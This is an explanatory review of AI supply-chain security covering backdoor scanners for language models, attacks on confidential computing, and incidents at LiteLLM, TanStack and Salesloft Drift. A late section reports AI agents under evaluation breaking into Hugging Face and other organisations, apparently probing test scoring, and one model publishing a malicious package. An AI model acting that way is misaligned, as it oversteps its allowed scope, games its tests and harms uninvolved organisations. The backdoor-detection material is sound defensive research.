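AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports tests of Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models that had learned to give one fixed reply (about 88%) and raised no false alarms on the clean models. For models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies, it reconstructed working triggers in most cases.

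Those are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but the sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The researchers also made the backdoored models themselves, and an attacker who has read the paper can make different ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

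Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanning method works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". A wrong dose inside an otherwise ordinary answer is closer to the varied outputs that are harder for the scanner to detect. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

One outside experiment suggests that memorisation may not always reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test is limited because the researchers used one sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, while Microsoft's scanner varies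 its settings widely. Still, the result is a reason not to expect 88% on backdoors of a different kind.

Other researchers look for traces of backdoors in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that at first had no false alarms. It then flagged two of six clean models trained with a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. But the margin was much narrower on other model families, and for one of them the threshold was based on a single clean model.

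The false alarms are the most useful part of that experiment for a buyer, because a vendor downloads models from strangers who may have used any training settings, while a research team knows how it trained its test models. Another scanner also rated clean models "suspicious" in the first trial in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which involved three backdoored and five clean models. During development, a harmless tutorial on encoding text triggered a false alarm. According to the paper, such checks don't establish how many backdoors a scanner would miss or how often it would raise false alarms in general use.

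In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began TrojAI, a programme in which outside teams built trojan detectors and separate teams tested them on models withheld from the builders. This independent testing makes the programme's conclusions more persuasive than a laboratory's test of its own tool. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analysing a model's weights is fast but works much less well on large models. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, though it takes far more computing power.

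They write that the number of possible inputs to large language models and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Less than two weeks later, Microsoft's researchers published their scanner, which avoids searching all possible phrases by getting the model to leak a short list. The two results can be reconciled, because the search is as hard as before when a model doesn't leak its trigger.

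TrojAI's teams also found "natural" trojans, triggers that a model acquires by accident when it learns a misleading shortcut from its data. Attackers may be able to exploit these too, so a scanner that flags a model nobody tampered with could have found a real weakness. This makes false alarms harder to count.

If a scanner finds a backdoor, the vendor would probably discard the model and look for another. According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. A defender also can't be certain that a cleaned model is free of the backdoor.

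A vendor that rents a hosted model can't run Microsoft's scanner because the vendor doesn't have the model files the scanner needs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers users who can only type prompts and read the replies, and who don't know the trigger. The host could also monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper cites experiments in which simple classifiers used this activity to separate imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly. Those experiments used purpose-built models, and according to the paper, the signal may not carry over to another model family or to a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.

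### Opening the server

Confidential computing is supposed to let the vendor use a rented machine without trusting the company that owns it. In 2025 academic researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that defeat this protection if the attacker can open the server and place a small device between the memory modules and their sockets.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains the weakness these attacks share. The processor encrypts everything it writes to protected memory, but as long as the key stays the same, it encrypts identical data at the same address the same way each time. Someone who records the traffic can't read it directly, but can see when values repeat and work out secrets from the pattern. TEE.fail works roughly this way. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which also exposes secrets. A firmware update won't correct the weakness,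 because the encryption is built into the processor.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of confidential computing, lists both attacks as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference. The Battering RAM paper describes its device as "low-cost" in its title. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a third attack, WireTap (2025), which also tapped the memory connection and broke the server version of SGX, an Intel technology for protecting parts of a program.

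According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail let attackers extract a complete certification key from machines using Intel's TDX and bypass one of the protections in AMD's equivalent. The Intel key is used to certify a machine's attestation reports, so someone who has it could sign a report for an unprotected machine and pass the vendor's check.

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded places, such as cloud data centres, resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install a device. Guarding the building helps against intruders but offers little protection against the cloud provider, whose own technicians have good reason to enter it and open servers. Where a chip maker excludes physical attacks from its claims, the vendor has to rely on the provider to control who touches the machine.

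Guards at the provider's data centre also don't help if the attacker uses a machine elsewhere. If someone bought a server, extracted its key at home and got the vendor's software to connect to it, the server's attestation report would carry a valid signature but usually no location. The vendor would therefore need separate evidence that the server belongs to the provider and is in its data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the machine have an organisation's endorsement as well as the chip maker's certificate.

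Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's built-in security processor and extracted the secret from which the chip derives the keys that sign its attestation reports.

Confidential computing reduces the number of people who could read a customer's data, but the provider probably remains one of them. The hospital's vendor should still ask who may enter the server room, whether anyone inspects machines after repairs, and which processors it is renting. The last question has become more important because a flaw in one generation of chips may not affect the next.

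### Two trials of AI bills of materials

Researchers have tested defences too, including tools that produce an AI bill of materials automatically instead of relying on the developer's own account.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training service that automatically writes the list of what went into a model. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but can't run any other code on the service. The service trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the record. The developer therefore can't list one dataset and train on another without breaking into the service or stealing its signing key.

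Producing the bill of materials added between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds to training jobs that took between 13 and 231 seconds on average, which is about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. The researchers varied the number of passes through the data, so these timings are of little use for predicting the overhead for files of several hundred gigabytes, which take much longer to hash. That overhead would probably still be small next to weeks of training.

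The evidence on security is thinner. According to the paper's abstract, the platform "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts", but the security evaluation consists of reasoning about kinds of attack and the measures against each. It does not report a series of tampering attempts or how many the platform caught. The reasoning is mostly sound, and the one-byte test by Nathanson and colleagues supports it for altered files. But that kind of test leaves out the harder attacks the Ghent team lists, such as escaping the isolated container where training runs or bypassing the step that creates the record.

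The platform checks that a dataset has the right structure, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data with a valid structure will pass. It also supports only a few kinds of TensorFlow model for tables and images, so nobody could use this version to train a chat assistant. The team calls it a proof of concept and doesn't intend it for production.

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended the CycloneDX format for secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as health records. Their software agents record what a program loads while it runs and check it against public databases of known flaws.

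The team first gave the checker 25 files, some real and some invented, and it caught every file that broke the format's rules. The errors included missing hashes, impossible timestamps and components of the wrong type, which are mistakes rather than attacks. A dishonest developer would follow the format but enter a false dataset name, and the team doesn't report testing that.

The researchers then used the records to rebuild software environments at four separate sites, and report 98.7% fidelity. At three sites, the rebuilt containers were bit-for-bit identical. The deviations occurred at the fourth, which blocked the outside connections that the tool needed to look up hashes. This is a drawback for a tool meant for secure environments, which are often designed to block such connections. The researchers propose using a local copy of the lookup service.

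When the tool searched for known flaws, 3.8% of the matches it reported were wrong (96.2% precision), and it missed 8.6% of the known flaws that were present (91.4% recall). Most of the misses involved components that were undocumented or whose version was unclear. These figures don't apply to poisoned datasets, which have no entries in databases of known flaws.

The time savings may persuade organisations to adopt such a tool. Checking the format of one record took 47 milliseconds, and looking up flaws took 2.3 seconds. Radanliev and colleagues report that an analyst's work on each validation fell from 110 minutes to 41. They tested the tool under controlled conditions, partly by replaying earlier workflows, and leave studies of everyday use in independent organisations to future work. An analyst who has to chase suppliers for missing information might save less time.

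Neither trial tested the finished system against a determined attacker. A fairly cheap next step would be to pay an outside team to falsify 100 records, keep secret which ones were changed, and publish how many the tool catches. TrojAI's evaluators have already tested backdoor detectors in much the same way, using withheld models.

### From a test result to a buyer's decision

Laboratory detection rates are hard to use without knowing how common backdoors are. Suppose a sharing site has 10,000 models, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoors but also flags 2% of clean models. The 2% is an assumption, but Microsoft's sample of 13 clean models is too small to rule it out. If ten of the site's models have backdoors, the scanner will find about nine of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 23 will be real. If 500 have backdoors, it will find 440 and raise 190 false alarms,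 so most alarms will be real.

The experiments are compatible with either case. Researchers choose how many backdoored models to put in a test, so the 41 that Microsoft used don't indicate how many are in circulation. The vendor would have to respond to the same alarm very differently in each case, and it can only learn which one applies from observations outside the laboratory.

Two members of the Trusted Tech Alliance took part in this research, Anthropic in the poisoning study and Microsoft in the scanner. To their credit, they published results about weaknesses in products like their own. But Anthropic's participation doesn't establish that its training data is clean. Microsoft's announcement presents the backdoor scanner as research. It also mentions that the company offers malware scanning for high-visibility models on its Foundry platform, but that is a different check. A Foundry customer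 would have to ask Microsoft which hosted models it has scanned for backdoors and how many it has rejected.

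## What past supply chain attacks show

In the best-documented supply chain attacks of recent years, criminals and spies mostly stole keys or tampered with software updates. No well-documented attack has yet used a backdoor in a model's weights, though such an attack would be among the hardest to notice.

In the most often cited case, from 2020, attackers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks, and added malicious code to an update. SolarWinds then signed and published it. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers went on to break into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the tampering in December 2020, about nine months after the first malicious update, while investigating a theft from its own network. Most published figures for supply chain attacks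 likewise count everyone who received the malicious software, and usually far fewer of them suffer a break-in.

### From a security scanner to AI companies

Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. Many developers run it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, build and publish a program. There, it may be able to read the keys that other steps need. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP put code into Trivy that collected such keys.

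The European Commission was one of the victims. CERT-EU (2026), the cyber security service of the EU's institutions, reports that the Commission received the altered scanner through its normal update channels. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's accounts on Amazon's cloud. The Commission's security staff saw alerts about unusual activity on 24 March, and the Commission shut the attackers out the next day. By then the attackers had copied data belonging to up to 71 clients of its web hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. On 28 March a different group, ShinyHunters, published 340 GB of the data, which included names and email addresses.

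CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy, because the dates match, the attackers took the kind of key that TeamPCP was after, and the Commission was running the altered version of Trivy. This evidence is circumstantial but good. Nothing in the account suggests a failure by Amazon, and under the shared responsibility model the Commission, as the customer, was responsible for keeping the key safe.

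The same campaign reached AI companies through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects an application to models from many providers. A vendor like the hospital's might well use it. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three weaknesses in their own pipeline. All its steps shared one environment, long-lived publishing keys were stored there, and the pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the altered one. Fixing any one of these would probably have stopped or slowed the attackers.

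On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched each machine for secrets such as cloud keys and database passwords and sent them to an outside server. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists more than 119,000 downloads. The number of affected companies is smaller, because one company's automated builds can download a package many times a day.

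The attack was discovered partly because a bug in the malware started endless copies of a process and crashed the machines it ran on (Trend Micro, 2026). Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Without the bug, the attackers might have kept collecting keys for much longer.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the registry and published a breakdown of the time. LiteLLM shared a script that customers could use to search their build records for the malicious versions, but by default it searched only up to 12:44 UTC. The upload was at 10:39, so by PyPI's figure the packages stayed available until 13:11. A customer who corrected the script's date but not its hours could have missed the last 27 minutes.

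PyPI also compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute. It estimates that 40% to 50% of installs were "unpinned", meaning they fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's own ready-made package for servers was not affected because it pinned its components to exact versions.

Suppose the hospital's vendor rebuilt its application at noon UTC that day. If its settings named LiteLLM without a version, the build would have fetched the malware, and the attackers could soon have had the password to the store of patient conversations. A lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, would have made the build fetch the old version. The vendor might never have chosen LiteLLM itself, because other AI tools install it as a component. In that case, the vendor would have learned of the problem from a bill of materials.

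### What the attackers reached through Mercor

Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, was the best-known AI company to confirm a breach through LiteLLM. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. Mercor did not answer questions about those claims. Reports that the thieves had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects were unconfirmed.

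The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. A scanner that Meta may never have used had infected a library used by Mercor, its supplier, and this put Meta's training secrets at risk.

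This was an early test of the Trusted Tech Alliance's promise, which Anthropic had signed less than six weeks before the attack. Mercor is the kind of supplier that "contractually binding security and quality assurances" should cover. But outsiders can't read Anthropic's contract with Mercor, so they can't tell whether it contained such assurances or whether Mercor broke them. The promise is less useful one step further up the chain, because LiteLLM is free to download and companies that download it usually sign no supply contract.

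Estimates of the campaign's size vary with what people count. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a running log for the SANS Internet Storm Center, quotes the technology chief of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, as knowing of "over 1,000 impacted SaaS environments", meaning customer set-ups of online software. It also cites a press estimate of about 500,000 machines. Mandiant's figure is stronger because the firm was working on the response, though it too is a statement to journalists, not a published count.

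According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website said it was certified to ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is an auditor's account of how a service provider's controls worked over a period. Delve, the company that had helped LiteLLM with compliance, was at the time denying an anonymous accusation that it issued fake reports. It said that independent licensed auditors wrote the reports. LiteLLM has since announced that it will be recertified with a different firm and look for independent auditors, as part of a commitment to transparency (Dholakia, *LiteLLM + Vanta*).

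A careful buyer who asked LiteLLM for its ISO 27001 certificate would have learned nothing about the unpinned scanner, even if the original audits were impeccable. The sample firmware clause for alliance members calls for both ISO 27001 and a yearly check of who used the signing keys. That check would be more relevant here, but a yearly schedule is slow compared with an attack that took hours.

### Malicious packages with genuine provenance

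The attackers who compromised TanStack, a set of free components for web applications, got past a stronger safeguard. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own account. On 11 May 2026, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages in all, including some from the French company Mistral AI.

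The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance records. The attackers ran their own code inside the project's build pipeline and stole the short-lived token the pipeline uses to prove its identity. The records named the right project, build platform and release procedure, so a buyer who checked both the signature and the signer would have accepted the packages.

Several reports said that the packages had reached SLSA's Build level 3, which would have counted against the framework. SLSA (2026) disputes this, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2 and that a level 3 platform would have blocked the attack by preventing one build from leaving a poisoned file for the next. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in this answer, but isolation between builds does separate the two levels. The maintainers also concede that the setting that first let the attackers in is outside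 the framework's scope.

A simpler safeguard might have shortened the attack. Both build runs that published the malware failed because one of TanStack's own tests detected a problem, but by then the packages were already on npm. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which could have revealed the attack within minutes.

The build platform was GitHub, owned by Microsoft, a member of the Trusted Tech Alliance. GitHub's build service let runs with different levels of trust share stored files. Developers can reach level 3 there by calling a shared release procedure, but they have to set it up themselves. Microsoft could probably protect more companies by making strong isolation the default than by adding clauses to its own supplier contracts.

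OpenAI was among the victims. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. With a stolen certificate, the attackers could have given a fake ChatGPT app a signature that looked genuine. OpenAI found no sign of misuse, but it replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

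After an earlier attack on Axios, another popular JavaScript package, OpenAI had begun introducing the right safeguard, a setting that blocks very new packages, but the two devices didn't have it yet. If a customer had asked in early May whether OpenAI was introducing waiting periods for new packages, the company could truthfully have said yes.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral package, which PyPI quarantined, says the malware had a one in six chance of trying to delete every file on machines in certain regions. An attack that tampered with software could therefore also have disrupted operations. After Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was attacked, it brought in Mandiant, whose investigators found no evidence that the attackers had altered the code that customers receive.

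### One chatbot supplier, hundreds of customers

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let companies connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer records. For each connection, Drift held a token that gave access to the account without a password.

Salesloft later said a Mandiant investigation had found that an intruder was in its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. The intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

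Customers were slow to learn the extent of the Salesloft token thefts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a "security issue" on 20 August and asked customers to renew their connections, without mentioning that anyone had stolen tokens. Google disclosed the thefts on 26 August. Three days later, Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reported that the thief had also targeted Drift's connections to other services, and that Google now advised customers to treat all tokens for Drift's connections as compromised.

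Google found no flaw in Salesforce. The attackers didn't need to forge a signature or alter a file, so most of the technical checks that work for models and packages would not have helped. Customers could have limited the damage by giving Drift access only to the records it needed and by cancelling connections they no longer used. A contract could have required Salesloft to tell customers promptly and in plain words that someone had stolen their tokens.

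The hospital would face the same problem if it let its chat assistant read the appointment system. The vendor would hold a token to that system, and anyone who stole the token could read whatever the assistant can. Standards that cover access rights and suppliers, such as ISO/IEC 27017, are relevant to this risk, but O-TTPS, a standard for ensuring that products are genuine, barely addresses it.

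### Malicious files on a model-sharing site

In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that contained malicious code. The site's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. Loading either one would have given an outsider remote control of the computer. According to *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply chain attacks, Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them. Developers also improved the scanning tool, which had failed to handle deliberately broken files properly.

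The two files did not imitate popular models, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a trial of the technique than a real attack. Nobody has publicly reported damage from them. The case therefore shows a gap in a scanner but gives little evidence of how often criminals attack companies this way. ReversingLabs sells security scanning, so it has a reason to publicise such gaps, but Hugging Face's quick removal of the files suggests that the finding was sound.

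File formats that can't run code would have stopped this attack, regardless of what the scanner missed. Researchers have produced poisoned weights in the laboratory. Criminals may not have bothered with them, because a stolen cloud key makes money sooner than a model that misbehaves when someone types an odd phrase. Or someone may have used poisoned weights without anyone noticing. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is true.

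### Confirmed flaws and unproven chips

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or reinstall the server remotely. Several server makers use controller firmware from the same supplier, AMI. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in this firmware, CVE-2024-54085, that let an outsider take over the controller without a password. The flaw received the highest severity score, 10 out of 10. In June the US cyber security agency, CISA, added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, but did not name victims.

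This flaw was apparently a programming mistake by one supplier, and there is no sign that anyone planted it. It spread because many manufacturers bought the same firmware. AMI had a fix ready when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, but each server maker had to adapt it before its customers could install it. A cloud provider with a bill of materials for its firmware could have found the affected servers quickly. It could also have followed the standard advice to keep the controllers on a separate network that outsiders can't reach, which would have blocked most attackers.

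Claims about deliberately planted hardware are less well supported. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied the report in detail. American and British authorities said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and returned to the subject in 2021, but nobody has yet shown one of the chips in public.

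AI accelerators have attracted similar claims. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence.

Hardware attacks could happen without being detected or made public. To look for a hidden circuit, a laboratory usually has to take the chip apart layer by layer, which destroys it, and finding nothing in one chip doesn't show that the next is clean. A state would probably be behind such an attack and aim it at a few targets, and intelligence agencies seldom publish what they do or find. A company whose controller behaves oddly may just replace the server. Chips also have no public registry like PyPI, which records every package with the time of its release.

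So the absence of proven cases is weak evidence either way. Confirmed flaws are still the better guide for a buyer with a limited budget. Keeping firmware up to date and closing off management controllers protect against attacks known to have happened, and cost far less than examining chips.

### AI agents as the source of an attack

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July 2026. The intrusion grew out of an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR thought the agents' main aim was to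 find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI contained the agents and published a technical report. In August it said it had also put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic stopped external evaluations of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

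Fifteen systems is far fewer than LiteLLM's 119,000 downloads, but these incidents don't fit supplier standards well. Those standards mostly treat an AI developer as a company that needs protection from its suppliers, or as a supplier whose product might be faulty. Here the developers endangered companies that had bought nothing from them in connection with the tests. ETSI's AI standard comes closest to addressing this problem, by requiring separate development environments. The alliance's promise about suppliers doesn't address it, even though Anthropic is a member. For people who install packages from PyPI, pinning versions and waiting before installing new releases work much the same whether a person or a model uploaded the malware.

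### Which safeguards fit which cases

The table shows how five kinds of safeguard would have affected each case, and the last column gives the most direct safeguard for that case. "Yes" means the safeguard would probably have stopped the attack for a company that used it, "limits" means it would have reduced the damage, and "finds" means it would have helped a company discover whether it was affected. These are judgements made with hindsight.

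| Case | Pinned versions and a waiting period | Narrow, short-lived keys | Buyer checks provenance | Isolated builds at the supplier | Bill of materials | Most direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No, undetected for months | No | No, signature was genuine | Perhaps | Little use | A better protected build system |
| Trivy and the European Commission, 2026 | Probably | Limits | Unclear | Unclear | Finds | Keys out of the scanner's reach |
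| LiteLLM, 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes, if LiteLLM had published records | Yes | Finds | Lock files with hashes |
| TanStack, 2026 | Yes | No, thieves used the key at once | No, records were valid | Yes, according to SLSA | Finds | Isolated builds |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | No | Limits | No | No | No | Narrow access for outside services |
| Models on Hugging Face, 2025 | No | Limits | Probably, signer unknown | No | No | File formats that can't run code |
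| AMI controller firmware, 2025 | No, waiting delays the fix | No | No | No | Finds | Separate network, fast updates |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | No | Unclear | No | No | No | Secure test environments |
| Anthropic model's package, 2026 | Probably | Limits | Probably | No | Finds | Secure test environments |

A company that relies on any single safeguard in the table will be exposed to most of these attacks. Pinning versions and waiting before installing new releases did best against malicious packages, and both take very little effort. A bill of materials would not have stopped any of the attacks, but in about half of them it would have shortened the search for affected software.

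Few of the standards explicitly call for these measures. ETSI's AI standard requires "secure software supply chain processes" but doesn't specify whether they include pinning, so a company that fetched the newest version of LiteLLM at every build could have argued that it conformed. PyPI and CERT-EU published much more specific advice after the attacks. PyPI suggests waiting three days before using new packages, and CERT-EU tells organisations to identify the outside tools in their pipelines by exact hash. These two lists would be a reasonable source for an alliance member looking for testable clauses.

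PyPI acknowledges that waiting has drawbacks. A company that delays every update by three days also delays urgent security fixes, unless its tools make an exception for them. Waiting could also make malware harder to detect. LiteLLM's malware was discovered because it crashed the machines of people who had installed it straight away. If every company waited, fewer users would run into such a bug early, and everyone would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages. PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day.

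The cases are a poor guide to how often attacks happen or which kind is most common. They include only attacks that someone discovered, often partly by luck. A bug exposed the malware in LiteLLM, and FireEye found the SolarWinds code while investigating a theft from the company. Attacks by more patient and skilled attackers would be missing from the table. Public registries and open source projects also publish far more about their failures than chip makers or closed software companies do, which makes open source look worse.

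Most of the details come from the victims, who have reasons to describe the damage cautiously. Both OpenAI and Grafana Labs' investigators report "no evidence" of harm, which is reassuring only to the extent that the logs they searched would have shown it. The Commission's case is unusually well documented, partly because EU law required it to notify CERT-EU, which then published its own account. By contrast, Salesloft's first public notice did not mention the stolen tokens.

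Safeguards can also look more effective in hindsight than they are. After the March attack, LiteLLM decided to replace its long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones. This was sensible because a thief can't save short-lived keys for later. Seven weeks afterwards, attackers stole a short-lived token while TanStack's pipeline was using it and published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes.

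## What measurements and surveys of current practice show

The safeguards that did best against the LiteLLM and TanStack attacks are cheap. Researchers can measure fairly well how many people use them on public model sites and package registries, where anyone can count files, signatures and records. They know much less about private systems, where they mostly have to ask people.

### Unsafe file formats

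Pickle, which comes with Python, is the main format that can run code while a model loads. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Based on file extensions, 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Pickle was the only model format in 4,553 repositories, and people downloaded such repositories more than 400 million times a month.

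Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle in a much lower share of newer repositories. Of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle. They used Hugging Face's own scan results where these existed and tested or inspected the remaining files.

The 45% and 9% figures, from about a year apart, are not directly comparable because Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of every age and Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. Older repositories often keep a pickle file beside a safe copy for people with old software. The difference in method probably matters less than the difference in age, since only 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of needing pickle turned out not to need it. New projects seem to avoid the format more often, but a vendor that picks a well-known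 older model still has a good chance of encountering it.

Counting every model changes the share again. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models on Hugging Face, only 6.6% of those released with weights use safetensors, a format that can't run code. But Erfan, Ryan and Rahman collected 2.94 million model records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), and only 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. So the 6.6% figure probably reflects abandoned experiments more than the models companies run.

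A file in an unsafe format is not necessarily malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a test in which researchers ran 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and used a tool to monitor their behavior. The tool flagged 23 files as suspicious, about three in 10,000. The researchers excluded nearly 11,000 files that need other software to run, and an attacker could use one of those.

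The test would probably miss a backdoor in the weights, because a model altered to give a wrong dose does nothing unusual to the computer it runs on. Nobody has a comparable figure for poisoned weights.

Some users lose a safeguard without noticing. Since late 2024, PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, has by default used a restricted loader that blocks dangerous operations in pickle files. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories against the loader's rules and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would block. Some library maintainers switch the loader off so that their users' models keep working. A company could therefore truthfully report that it runs a version of PyTorch with safe loading, even though a library it installed has disabled the feature.

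### Signatures and provenance records

No one seems to have published a count of signed models on any public hub. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue using the OpenSSF format, but that the signature check must still be enforced manually at download. The business software company Red Hat ships a tool that can check signatures automatically, but only for programs that an administrator has labelled for it.

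Researchers have better figures for ordinary software packages. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) looked at four package registries, npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). Between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had a provenance record for their latest release, depending on the registry.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, gives far higher shares for npm: 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly drawn ones. Both studies can be right, because Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and early September 2026. In one of the samples, about half of the popular candidates and only 14% of the random ones met that condition. The lower figures include many packages that nobody has updated for years. An application may still depend on some of those, so the hospital's vendor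 can't assume that its own packages resemble the popular group.

Nearly all packages are signed where the registry requires signatures or adds them itself. In three of Santos-Grueiro's samples, 99% of packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, had signatures, which the registry requires for every file. On npm the share was 100%, because npm signs each release with its own key. That signature shows that the file came from npm, but a malicious version uploaded from a stolen account gets one too. A company's report that all its packages are signed may therefore reflect a registry's rule rather than the company's choice of suppliers.

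### Can an outsider repeat the build?

A provenance record should help an outsider check that a package matches its public source code. Solarin and colleagues tested this on the latest releases of 34,005 packages as of May 2026. Their software looked for the source code and build tools, rebuilt each package and compared the result with the published one. It accepted small differences in details such as timestamps and documentation if the code was the same.

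The following results are for packages without provenance records. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Registry | Rebuild finished | Match, among finished rebuilds | Match, among all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | about 65% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | about 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | about 32% |
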